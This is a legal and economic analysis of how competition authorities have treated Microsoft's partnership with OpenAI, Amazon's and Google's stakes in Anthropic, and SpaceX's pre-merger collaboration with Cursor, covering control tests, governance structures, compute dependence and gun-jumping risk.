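Groza and Oudin report that by July 2024 the European Commission had concluded that Microsoft did not have a controlling influence over OpenAI. The Commission published little about its reasons, so Groza and Oudin tried to reconstruct them from earlier cases. In Sollac/BAMESA, the Commission had found that a supplier of essential inputs controlled a company in which it held only 30%. Microsoft also supplied essential inputs and had a larger stake, but that stake gave it almost no say in how OpenAI was run. Groza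 and Oudin thought it would be a stretch to claim that a non-voting observer controlled the nonprofit's board. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that "the story is not over", leaving open the possibility of another review.

In November 2023, Germany's Federal Cartel Office also announced that the partnership was not subject to merger control, because OpenAI had lacked substantial operations in Germany when Microsoft first gained influence. The same test later kept the office from reviewing the Inflection deal. The Commission had a different reason, which concerned the strength of Microsoft's rights. The German office said it might have to review the partnership again if Microsoft increased its influence, since OpenAI had become much more active in Germany.

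In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers any acquisition of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer does not gain control. Groza and Oudin cite a case in which an exclusive licence to distribute a television series, with a 27.5% commission, counted as an acquisition of assets. By analogy, Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models might have counted too, though the government would still have had to show likely harm to competition.

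The FTC's published work on the partnership is its January 2025 study, in which the agency reached no view on whether the partnership was lawful. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had also opened a broad antitrust investigation into Microsoft, covering cloud services, software licensing and AI. That investigation has no known outcome.

### How the agreement has changed since

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its for-profit company as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also a stated public purpose. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, as Vaithyanathan describes. The two companies amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026.

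| | 2023 agreements | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | First refusal on new capacity | No first refusal | OpenAI may serve all its products from any cloud |
| Licence | Exclusive, but excludes AGI | Unchanged | Extends to technology after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's financial return | Capped | Unchanged | About 27% of the company, with no cap on the investment return | OpenAI's revenue payments end in 2030 and have a total cap |

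The October 2025 changes reduced Microsoft's power in some ways, but they also gave it rights to technology developed after AGI and removed the cap on its investment return. Nadella admitted at the trial that Microsoft now holds more of the for-profit company than the nonprofit does. If its shares carry voting rights, Microsoft would ordinarily have had to notify the US agencies before acquiring them, although such filings are confidential.

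The new stake is also above Germany's 25% threshold, but no German decision on the October 2025 deal is known. Microsoft's earlier interest in the LLC may already have counted as more than 25%, in which case exchanging it for shares might not have crossed the threshold again.

Later fundraising has probably reduced Microsoft's percentage. In March 2026 OpenAI completed a $122 billion round that valued it at $852 billion including the new money, according to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*. If investors bought only new shares at that price, a 27% holder that bought none would have ended up with

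27% × (852 − 122) / 852 ≈ 23.1%.

Microsoft took part in the round, so its actual share is probably somewhat higher.

Under the original **AGI clause**, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI could stop its payments to Microsoft if it reached AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to claim that a system qualified, and Microsoft had one to disagree. The October 2025 terms required an independent panel to verify any such claim. In April 2026 the companies removed the clause that could have ended the payments. OpenAI says it will now pay the same percentage of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", while Microsoft will stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

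Removing the clause makes it easier to assess a model honestly, because finding that it is AGI no longer ends these payments. But it also removes a threat that OpenAI could have used in negotiations with Microsoft. The announcement did not mention the panel, whose verdict matters less now that both the payments and the licence have fixed end dates.

The April amendment has clearer benefits for OpenAI's sales. Denise Dresser, who leads revenue at OpenAI, had written in an internal memo that the original terms limited the company's access to business customers, according to Quartz (2026). In February Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon. OpenAI also had a cloud deal with Google, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), so the amendment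 partly permitted a change that had already begun.

More details may become public if OpenAI lists its shares. It announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A public version would probably have to describe any important consent rights that Microsoft still has.

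### Did renegotiation keep the deal outside merger law?

Vaithyanathan argues that the evidence that kept the partnership outside merger law came from changes made while the CMA was investigating. In this view, OpenAI remained dependent on Microsoft, but the dependence changed into a large shareholding and new contractual rights, and at no stage amounted to control.

The timing partly supports this criticism. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the inquiry took 15 months and that important terms changed during it. The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, so an arrangement that might have counted as control in 2023 could pass in 2025. The CMA did not say what it would have decided under the old compute terms. It also did not obtain a binding promise to keep the new ones, which it might have done if it had found that it had jurisdiction and then that there was harm to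 competition.

Other critics suspected that the government's demand for economic growth had influenced the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA launched its formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The one-day inquiry is poor evidence of political pressure, because the CMA had been collecting documents and submissions since December 2023. The CMA also had a legal reason to be cautious about finding control, because it had to show that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy.

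Microsoft's conduct after the CMA closed its inquiry is the best reply to Vaithyanathan. If the companies had changed the terms only to get through the review, Microsoft could have tried to recover its old position afterwards. Instead, it gave up its right of first refusal seven months later and its exclusivity the following year. OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to want these changes, because it needed more compute and wanted to sell to customers on other clouds. The renegotiation therefore reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for compute and distribution, whatever part the inquiry played in prompting it.

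OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft, but it still depends on strategic investors. Under the February 2026 deal, Amazon promised OpenAI a very large investment and became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. Having two rival suppliers makes OpenAI harder to threaten, because each can replace some of what the other provides. But neither the UK decision nor the later amendments would prevent either supplier from asking for a say over releases in return for the next large supply of chips.

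## How have regulators judged Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic?

No competition authority is known to have found that Amazon or Google controls Anthropic. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its Amazon inquiry because Anthropic did too little business in the UK, without deciding how much influence Amazon had. Two months later it closed its Google inquiry because it found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Both investors have committed far more money since then, and Anthropic has grown so much that it would probably now meet the size test that ended the Amazon inquiry.

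### What the two investors hold

Anthropic published its registration statement in October 2026 and amended it in November, before a stock market listing planned for 19 November. Under the amended filing, Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the proposed share price of $70 to $78, the two stakes would together be worth roughly $260 billion to $290 billion.

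Amazon's and Google's Class N shares in Anthropic carry no general voting rights. If Amazon sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become ordinary shares that the buyer can vote.

Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the conversion price as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Amazon has converted only some of its notes. Converting the rest would give it about 1.56 billion more shares, worth some $109 billion at $70 each. It would then own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of Anthropic, up from the 1.92 billion shares reported in Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. Because the conversion price is so low, Amazon gains or loses on the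 unconverted notes almost as if it already owned the shares.

Contracts cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, though Amazon has chosen not to, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A cap that the investor can lift at will does little to protect Anthropic. Amazon's 14.7% figure is probably above the 12% cap because the two percentages use different totals. Clubic's valuation of about $1,405 billion at $78 a share counts shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. It implies a total of about 18 billion shares, of which Amazon's 1.92 billion would be 10.7%.

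NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer. Google had no right to appoint directors when the CMA reviewed its investment in 2024. But both companies had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA redacted the examples of these issues, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include model releases.

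Amazon also obtained a right to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, early enough to make a counteroffer. The CMA mentions this right in its *Summary of phase 1 decision* but redacts it in the full decision. The right might make other bidders hesitate, because Amazon would learn of their offers and could beat them, but it does not let Amazon block a sale. No published account describes Amazon or Google having a veto over Anthropic's releases.

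### Who decides whether Anthropic releases a model?

Anthropic's managers decide when a model is ready, and its board supervises them. An investor that wanted to influence releases through its shares would need a say in choosing the board. Anthropic has divided the power to choose directors among five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
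|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9% on general matters, shared among all holders |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Amazon, Google and other strategic partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can replace the directors who could. The founders use their share to choose who fills the remaining board seats. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven can settle an ordinary question. Amazon and Google take no part in choosing either group of directors.

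The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission alongside shareholders' profits, and it warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that mission. An investor who wanted an earlier launch would therefore have trouble arguing that the directors owe shareholders the earliest possible date.

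These arrangements protect Anthropic from its investors, but they protect the trust less well from Anthropic itself. The newsletter thezvi concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Amazon and Google have no vote on such a move.

Class N shares carry a vote only where the law requires one. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, gives non-voting shareholders a separate class vote on charter changes that damage their class's special rights. Amazon will hold 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%, so together they could block a change that, for example, stopped the shares from converting to voting shares when sold. A change to the trust's power to elect directors probably would not trigger this vote, because it would take nothing from Class N. Delaware's Supreme Court read the rule narrowly in 2024, when it denied non-voting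 shareholders of Snap and Fox a separate vote on a change that limited officers' liability. An investor could still have a private contract that requires its consent to changes in the trust, although no published account mentions one.

### The Amazon decision

The CMA decided the Amazon case on 27 September 2024. By then Amazon had invested $4 billion through notes that could convert only into non-voting shares, and had become Anthropic's main cloud provider. Anthropic used Amazon's own AI chips, sold its models through Amazon's Bedrock service and licensed them for use in Amazon's products. None of these arrangements was exclusive.

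The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepted that a compute or distribution agreement can give an investor material influence over a developer if it makes the developer dependent enough, and that rights to consult and advise can contribute. Amazon denied having any such influence. The CMA did not decide whether it did, because the deal was too small to meet the separate size requirement in UK merger law.

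The CMA had jurisdiction over a deal only if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or if the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million. The CMA tried several ways of defining what the companies sold and measuring their shares, but none produced a share of 25%. Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* quotes Amazon welcoming the authority's "acknowledging its lack of jurisdiction". That is a fair description of the decision, whereas headlines saying the CMA had cleared the partnership wrongly suggested that it had assessed the effect on competition.

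The turnover threshold has been £100 million, or about $130 million, since January 2025. Anthropic's worldwide revenue was nearly $4.6 billion that year, and a little over a third of it came from outside the United States. If British customers accounted for even a tenth of the foreign sales, Anthropic's UK turnover would exceed the threshold. In a new inquiry into Amazon, the CMA would then have to answer the question about influence that it left open in 2024.

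### The Google decision

Google's case, decided on 19 November 2024, also failed the turnover test. But Google and Anthropic each offered one of the world's leading families of models, and the CMA did not decide whether their combined share was large enough. Instead, it considered whether Google had material influence over Anthropic and found that it did not.

According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google held a non-voting minority stake, had no right to appoint directors, and held notes that could convert only into non-voting shares. Anthropic confirmed that, as far as it knew, none of the trust's trustees had ever worked at Google. The CMA also examined Google's role as a source of compute, distribution and funding, and read a large number of internal documents for signs that Google had influence by other routes.

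The law firm Weil notes that the CMA emphasized that the compute and distribution agreements were not exclusive. If Google had obstructed Anthropic, Anthropic could have trained on Amazon's machines and sold through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI had no such alternative in its early years with Microsoft.

The CMA had more to consider with Google's consultation right. It said such a right could in principle let an investor influence a company's commercial policy. It noted that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights, but did not treat this as decisive. A shared right gives Google no special access, but Google also supplied Anthropic's chips, and the CMA assessed the right together with the supply contracts.

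Google's right was in a side letter, an agreement separate from the terms of its shares, so a review of those terms alone would not have revealed it. The companies first signed the letter in October 2022, but the CMA learned what it contained only in April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry.

An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in the East Anglian Daily Times, welcomed the outcome and called Anthropic "an independent company". The decision supports that description as of November 2024. The decision would be a poor precedent for an investor with a veto over releases, because it depended heavily on Google having no formal power over Anthropic. The CMA's guidance also allows it to consider whether a company has become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with its investor. That could cover a case where Anthropic dropped a model without any demand from Google.

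### The US search case

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department and a group of states proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, since AI assistants might become rivals to its search engine. Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money, which would help larger AI companies.

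The government withdrew the demand in March 2025, saying that it might have unintended effects on the AI industry, and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Notice would be more useful in AI than in most industries, because Google buys notes and non-voting shares, which ordinarily need no HSR filing. But notice would only give the government time to review an investment, and it would still have to sue to stop one.

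In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Mehta barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google kept its stake in Anthropic. Press coverage focused on Chrome and the search data, so a lawyer who wants to rely on the notice requirement would need to confirm that the judgment includes it. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government did so in February.

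The case concerned search, so the court did not need to decide whether Google influenced Anthropic's decisions. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that court documents from the case put Google's stake at roughly 14%, with a contractual limit of 15%.

### The 2026 investments

In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more. Google invested $10 billion and promised up to $30 billion more. Accounts of the prospectus differ on how much Amazon has paid so far. NDTV Profit reports $13 billion invested since 2023 with up to $20 billion to come, and Hindustan Times reports about $18 billion with up to $15 billion to come. Both add up to $33 billion, so they probably differ only on whether a single $5 billion instalment has been paid.

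Google also agreed to buy about $10 billion of Class N shares alongside the listing, which reduces what it may still have to pay under its April promise. AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC joined the same private sale. All six make or rent out hardware that AI developers need, so more of Anthropic's shares will belong to companies that profit from its spending on computing.

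No authority is known to have reviewed the April investments or the November share sale. Brazil's September ruling on Amazon and Anthropic did not rule out another review. In the UK, the CMA has four months to refer a completed deal, so its time to refer investments made and announced in April would ordinarily have run out in August. A later step, such as the November share sale, might start a new four-month period, but only if it brought a new level of influence.

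### Is Anthropic independent of its suppliers?

Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon and Google bill these customers, keep about 16 cents of each dollar and pass the rest to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60% of what customers owed Anthropic.

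OpenAI complains that Anthropic inflates its revenue by including the fees that cloud providers keep from sales. This matters little here, because removing those fees from both figures lowers the 47% only to about 43%.

Anthropic's dependence on the cloud providers may have peaked, though a fall in one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Clubic reports that the providers' share of revenue, including Microsoft's, was 48% in the first half of 2026 and about 44% over the first nine months. Revenue was $16.3 billion for the half-year, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $33 billion for the nine months, so the share in the third quarter alone must have been about 40%.

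Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Together that is about a quarter of its $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon materially breaches it. A long contract protects Anthropic from the sudden loss of computers that SpaceX's 90-day exit makes possible, but it also prevents Anthropic from responding to pressure from Amazon by taking all its business elsewhere.

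Changing suppliers would be slow even without the contracts. Anthropic says the move would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, partly because it has adapted its models to each supplier's chips. Anthropic may also rely on Google's technology more than its Google contract shows, because it has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips.

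In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and says that they can see its pricing and commercial terms. It warns that they might use that knowledge when deciding how much compute to give Anthropic and how hard to sell its models, and that they might favour their own models. Companies disclose such risks because shareholders may sue over any they omit. The warnings are therefore good evidence that Amazon and Google have the means to put pressure on Anthropic, but they do not establish that either has done so.

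Vaithyanathan adds that a supplier can learn about a developer's technical plans and usage through ordinary billing. The supplier does not need voting rights to get this information, and Anthropic's share structure does not limit what it can learn or how it uses it. Separating staff and restricting use of the information would provide such limits, but published accounts do not show whether the cloud contracts require either.

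The case for Anthropic's independence is stronger than these figures suggest, because its suppliers compete with one another. Suppose Amazon sold a quarter of Anthropic's output and, to punish it for a release, stopped offering Claude. If half of those sales moved to Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself, Anthropic would lose an eighth of its total sales, but Amazon would lose its fees on the whole quarter and push its own customers towards its rivals. Amazon also has an interest of nearly 24% in Anthropic, including its notes, so every $1 billion fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $240 million.

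Anthropic also held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, out of $141.1 billion it had ever raised, according to thezvi. Amazon's remaining $15 billion is about 11% of those holdings, so a threat to withhold it would not endanger the company. The CMA is concerned about financial dependence when an investor could threaten to withdraw its loans, and that concern fits Anthropic less well now than it did in 2024.

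Compute is the more plausible source of influence, because a developer can't buy chips when no supplier has any to spare. If Amazon and Google were short of capacity in the month of a launch, each would have to choose between Anthropic's models and its own. A regulator could test for this by checking whether each provider delivered less capacity to Anthropic before launches that competed with the provider's own products than before other launches. The prospectus does not contain these delivery records, and the CMA published none in 2024.

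The payment terms could affect when Anthropic releases models even if neither Amazon nor Google asks for a delay or a faster release. Amazon will pay its promised $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity, and Google's further payments depend on performance targets that the published accounts do not describe. If one of Google's targets were annual revenue, and Anthropic expected a new model to take it past that target in June, three more months of safety tests would delay Google's payment as well as the sales. With more than $130 billion in hand, Anthropic could afford to wait, but a developer with less cash might shorten the tests.

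## What happened when SpaceX and Cursor worked together before their merger closed?

SpaceX and Cursor worked together on an AI model for about two months before they signed a merger agreement, and about four months before the merger closed. There is no public sign that any authority investigated them for gun-jumping. The merger agreement gave SpaceX no express veto over Cursor's models, but it gave SpaceX the right to approve many of Cursor's larger contracts and some of its hiring. The contract for the joint work is not public, so outsiders cannot tell who controlled the resulting model.

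### From the option to the closing

SpaceX took over xAI, the maker of Grok, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). The takeover made SpaceX a competitor of Cursor, which had its own coding model, Composer. Musk ordered layoffs at xAI in March, frustrated that its models were worse at coding than Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, according to The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees*. Cursor had reached $2 billion in annualised revenue by February, but it wrote in its April announcement of the partnership that a shortage of compute had held back its model training.

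The two companies signed a confidentiality agreement on 6 April and two larger contracts on 19 April, according to the merger agreement attached to SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. One of the larger contracts was the call option. The other, the Compute Agreement, apparently covered both the computers Cursor would use and the work it would do for SpaceX. SpaceX announced the arrangement two days later and said the companies were "now working closely together", Bloomberg reported. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cursor dropped a funding round because of the deal.

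SpaceX was to pay the $60 billion price entirely in its own shares, Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Next Web, SpaceX could exercise the option only during a 30-day window that opened shortly after its stock market listing, and would owe Cursor $10 billion if it did not do so by the end of 2026. SpaceX had not yet priced its shares on 1 June, and it exercised the option before signing the merger agreement on 16 June, so it probably did so between those dates.

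On the day the merger agreement was signed, SpaceX said it had been jointly training a model with Cursor "for the past few months" (The National, 2026). SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July, according to its second-quarter results (SpaceX, 2026). A news item carried by Webull, an online trading platform, describes the release as a joint launch of a model for coding, finance and legal work. The merger closed on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited by Verdict (2026).

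### What xAI's lawyer told the staff

By May, Cursor employees were working inside xAI's offices. James Burnham, xAI's general counsel, then sent guidelines to xAI's staff on dealing with Cursor's employees. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026) cites anonymous people familiar with the matter. The Next Web, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the guidelines went out on the day SpaceX filed for its listing. That was 20 May, a month after the companies signed the Compute Agreement.

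Burnham allowed xAI's engineers to share data and code with Cursor to train the joint model. Each company could also use the other's intellectual property, including Grok, to develop it. Staff could not use Cursor's resources for anything else and had to limit contact to what the technical partnership required. Burnham reminded them that the companies had to operate independently until the deal received clearance, and warned that regulators might subpoena their conversations.

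An xAI engineer could therefore use Cursor's code to train the joint model, but not to fix an unrelated part of Grok. The partnership would not have justified any discussion of prices between the two sales teams.

These limits are sensible, but they protect Cursor less than they seem to. If Grok 4.5 was the joint model, as its joint launch suggests, the guidelines allowed Cursor's data to be used only to improve the buyer's main product, which was also the most valuable use. Whether that was lawful depends on the Compute Agreement and how the companies carried it out, not on internal guidelines.

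The late date is awkward for SpaceX because engineers from two competing companies had apparently shared offices for weeks before the lawyer set out these rules, and no earlier guidance is known. But a company can send a reminder because a risk is obvious, even if no one has done anything wrong. The reports do not describe any exchange that broke the rules or mention prices or customer lists.

### What SpaceX could approve at Cursor

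The merger agreement required Cursor to run its business in the ordinary course and to get SpaceX's written consent for a long list of other actions. SpaceX could not withhold consent unreasonably, and Cursor could go ahead if SpaceX did not refuse within five business days. XCL, by contrast, could refuse EP Energy's requests at its sole discretion.

| What Cursor wanted to do | Did it need SpaceX's consent? |
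|---|---|
| Release a new coding model | No express requirement |
| Enter a new line of business | Yes |
| Spend on capital projects | Yes, above $5 million in total outside an agreed schedule |
| Borrow money | Yes, whatever the amount |
| Sign a material contract | Yes, unless it was routine and either lasted no more than a year or allowed Cursor to leave on less than 90 days' notice |
| Rent property or equipment | Yes, for more than a year or more than $500,000 a year |
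| Hire someone | Yes, if base pay exceeded $500,000 |
| Dismiss someone | Yes, if base pay exceeded $300,000 |
| License its technology | Yes, except for ordinary non-exclusive licences that came with its products |

These rules had exceptions in a separate schedule, which SpaceX left out of the public filing, so some requirements that look strict may have had little effect.

Cursor could release an improved version of Composer without SpaceX's consent, because coding models were already part of its business. A model for lawyers might have needed consent as a new line of business. Publishing a model's weights might also have needed consent, because Cursor would have been licensing its technology outside its ordinary product licences. This restriction on publishing weights is the closest the published covenants come to a veto over a release. It is also the kind of veto a buyer can best defend,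 since Cursor could not have taken the weights back if the merger had failed.

The limits on contracts and rentals may have mattered more to Cursor's models than the clause on new business. A contract for cloud computing is ordinarily a service, but one for dedicated machines can be a lease of equipment. Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $8,400 a month for each GPU. At that price, $500,000 a year would rent

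$500,000 / ($8,400 × 12) ≈ 5 GPUs.

Even at the lower price in Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX, that amount would rent only about 11 chips. Unless the schedule contained an exception, Cursor might have needed SpaceX's consent to lease almost any useful number of chips from another supplier. SpaceX supplied Cursor's compute, so a refusal would have kept Cursor dependent on it. Cursor could have argued that a refusal was unreasonable, but it would have lost time in the dispute.

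The contract clause could also have affected which models Cursor offered its customers. The merger agreement mentions Cursor's "model partners", some of which presumably competed with Grok. A two-year supply agreement with one of them might have needed SpaceX's consent if it counted as a material contract. SpaceX might therefore have been able to use the clause to favour Grok, though no report says it did.

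The rules on staff resemble Qualcomm's veto over Flarion's hiring and Altice's over PT Portugal's managers. The $500,000 base salary threshold is high enough that most hires would not need SpaceX's consent. But Cursor also needed consent to grant anyone shares or options, which start-ups commonly use to recruit engineers. If the unpublished schedule did not set aside a pool of shares for new staff, SpaceX had an indirect say over far more hires than those above the salary threshold.

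On paper, the agreement was stricter about information. SpaceX could inspect Cursor's books, records and offices and speak to its staff, subject to the law and the April confidentiality agreement. It could use what it learned only for purposes related to completing the merger. The section on access did not require a clean team, although the companies could restrict antitrust documents to outside lawyers. These limits were difficult to apply in practice because SpaceX also received information from Cursor under the Compute Agreement and could use that information to train a model. An engineer who saw both sets of information would have had to keep track of which contract covered each fact.

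### Who controlled Grok 4.5?

No published contract states who owned the joint model or who decided when to release it. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* (2026) notes that the merger filing does not disclose the Compute Agreement's terms. The best available evidence is what the companies called the model and how SpaceX would have paid for the work.

SpaceX released the model under its own brand and called it "our most powerful AI model yet" in its results. The merger agreement refers to deferred payment for Cursor's "services" under the Compute Agreement. These facts suggest that the model belonged to SpaceX and that Cursor worked on it as a contractor. If so, SpaceX was deciding when to release its own product, which does not indicate control over Cursor.

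The companies at first described the partnership as a way to develop Cursor's own model, Composer. In April, SiliconANGLE reported that Cursor would use SpaceX's chips to train the next version, Composer 2.5. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, called the arrangement a partnership to "scale up Composer", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. By July, however, the product they launched together was a Grok model. They may have planned both models from the start. But if Cursor had put its own model aside so that its engineers could work on the buyer's, customers would have lost an independent product before the merger closed. There is no public evidence that this happened.

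An investigator would want to know whether Cursor could have refused SpaceX. If Cursor could have withheld its data, kept its engineers on Composer and launched a competing model the same week, it was still making its own decisions. A term that let SpaceX reassign Cursor's engineers or postpone Composer would be much closer to XCL's order to stop drilling.

### Was the partnership separate from the purchase?

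A stand-alone contract to train a model would be unremarkable. The argument for gun-jumping is that the Compute Agreement was the first stage of the purchase, as Duke's agreement with Calpine was. The companies signed it on the same day as the option. Cursor later wrote that the closing "completes the acquisition process that started in April", when the companies had announced the partnership. That describes the partnership and the acquisition as one process, though Cursor may have been writing loosely to celebrate the closing.

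The merger agreement also let SpaceX abandon the merger if it ended the Compute Agreement over a specified material breach by Cursor. The two agreements were still separate contracts, and The Next Web called the partnership legally separate from the possible acquisition.

The payment terms are the most interesting evidence because both sides can use them. Under the merger agreement, SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion if Cursor ended the deal because SpaceX had broken its promises or refused to close. It would owe only $4 billion if antitrust law was the obstacle. In either case, the companies would treat 85% of the money as deferred pay for Cursor's services and 15% as a fee for ending the merger. The pay for services would therefore be

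0.85 × $10 billion = $8.5 billion

if SpaceX walked away, but

0.85 × $4 billion = $3.4 billion

if an authority stopped the merger.

SpaceX can say that it had promised to pay for the work even if it never bought Cursor, which Duke could not say about its agreement. The government could reply that pay for services ordinarily depends on the services. Here SpaceX would have paid $5.1 billion less for the same months of work if an authority had objected to the merger. The companies may have agreed to share the risk of a prohibition, and merger agreements often include a fee for that. But they called most of this fee pay for services, so the amount is weak evidence of what the work alone was worth.

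The argument that the companies did not jump the gun relies more on Cursor's need for compute. Unlike Duke's agreement, this one had an obvious purpose apart from the purchase, and Business Insider had reported the plan to supply the chips the week before SpaceX announced the option. This timing helps SpaceX a little less than it might, because the companies had already signed the confidentiality agreement they later used for the merger, so they may have been discussing a purchase before the report appeared.

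Cursor also kept its business. Its customers included 67% of the Fortune 500, according to The Next Web, and no published account describes SpaceX setting its prices, choosing its customers or cancelling its products. The companies in the XCL and Flakeboard cases reduced what customers could buy, whereas SpaceX and Cursor added a model, which they said cost less to use than competing ones. The added model would help them under section 1 of the Sherman Act, where a court weighs a collaboration's benefits against its harm to competition, but less under the HSR Act, where the government does not need to show harm.

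The collaboration may have given SpaceX a better coding model, which it would have kept even if an authority had blocked the merger. xAI was behind in coding, and Cursor had the data and engineers to help it improve. If the deal had collapsed in September, SpaceX could have reversed the office arrangements, but it could hardly have removed the effects of training Grok on Cursor's data. Merger review is supposed to prevent this sort of irreversible change. The counterargument is that any joint training contract has the same effect, and two competitors may sign one without planning to merge.

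On the public evidence, the collaboration alone does not look like a transfer of beneficial ownership, because Cursor apparently kept deciding what to sell and to whom. The legal risk is greater for what staff exchanged before Burnham sent the guidelines and for how SpaceX used its consent rights after signing. The Compute Agreement could change this assessment, particularly if it gave SpaceX a say over Composer.

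### How the legal position changed between April and August

**At the option.** SpaceX did not need to make an HSR filing when it acquired the option, and it could still decide not to buy. It could not leave for free, however. Let *V* be Cursor's value in billions of dollars. SpaceX could buy the company for $60 billion or, according to the reported terms, pay $10 billion and leave, so its gain or loss on the purchase decision was

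max(*V* − 60, −10).

If Cursor's value rose to $80 billion, SpaceX would gain $20 billion by buying it. If the value fell to $55 billion, SpaceX would lose $5 billion by buying it but $10 billion by not buying it. SpaceX would decline to buy only if it thought Cursor was worth less than $50 billion.

SpaceX therefore already had much of an owner's exposure to gains and losses, which is one sign of beneficial ownership. Canon was more exposed because it had paid the full price in advance and would have borne the whole of any fall in value. Until SpaceX's owners made their decision, Cursor's shareholders would bear any fall in value below $50 billion.

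Cursor's side of the deal was more settled than SpaceX's. The companies had prepared the disclosure schedules for the merger agreement by 19 April. Cursor had also agreed to seek support and voting proxies from certain shareholders when it signed the option or soon afterwards. The argument that no purchase was yet certain is correct, but the uncertainty was mostly about whether SpaceX would go ahead with the purchase. Fortune wrote at the beginning of June that it very probably would.

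Under the government's warning in the XCL case, much depends on whether SpaceX already intended in April to buy Cursor. An option is good evidence of interest, but a company may buy one because it has not yet decided. SpaceX's internal messages from April would be important evidence. If they showed a plan to buy Cursor as soon as the listing was complete, the joint work would look like early integration, whereas a real debate about whether to buy would support SpaceX's account.

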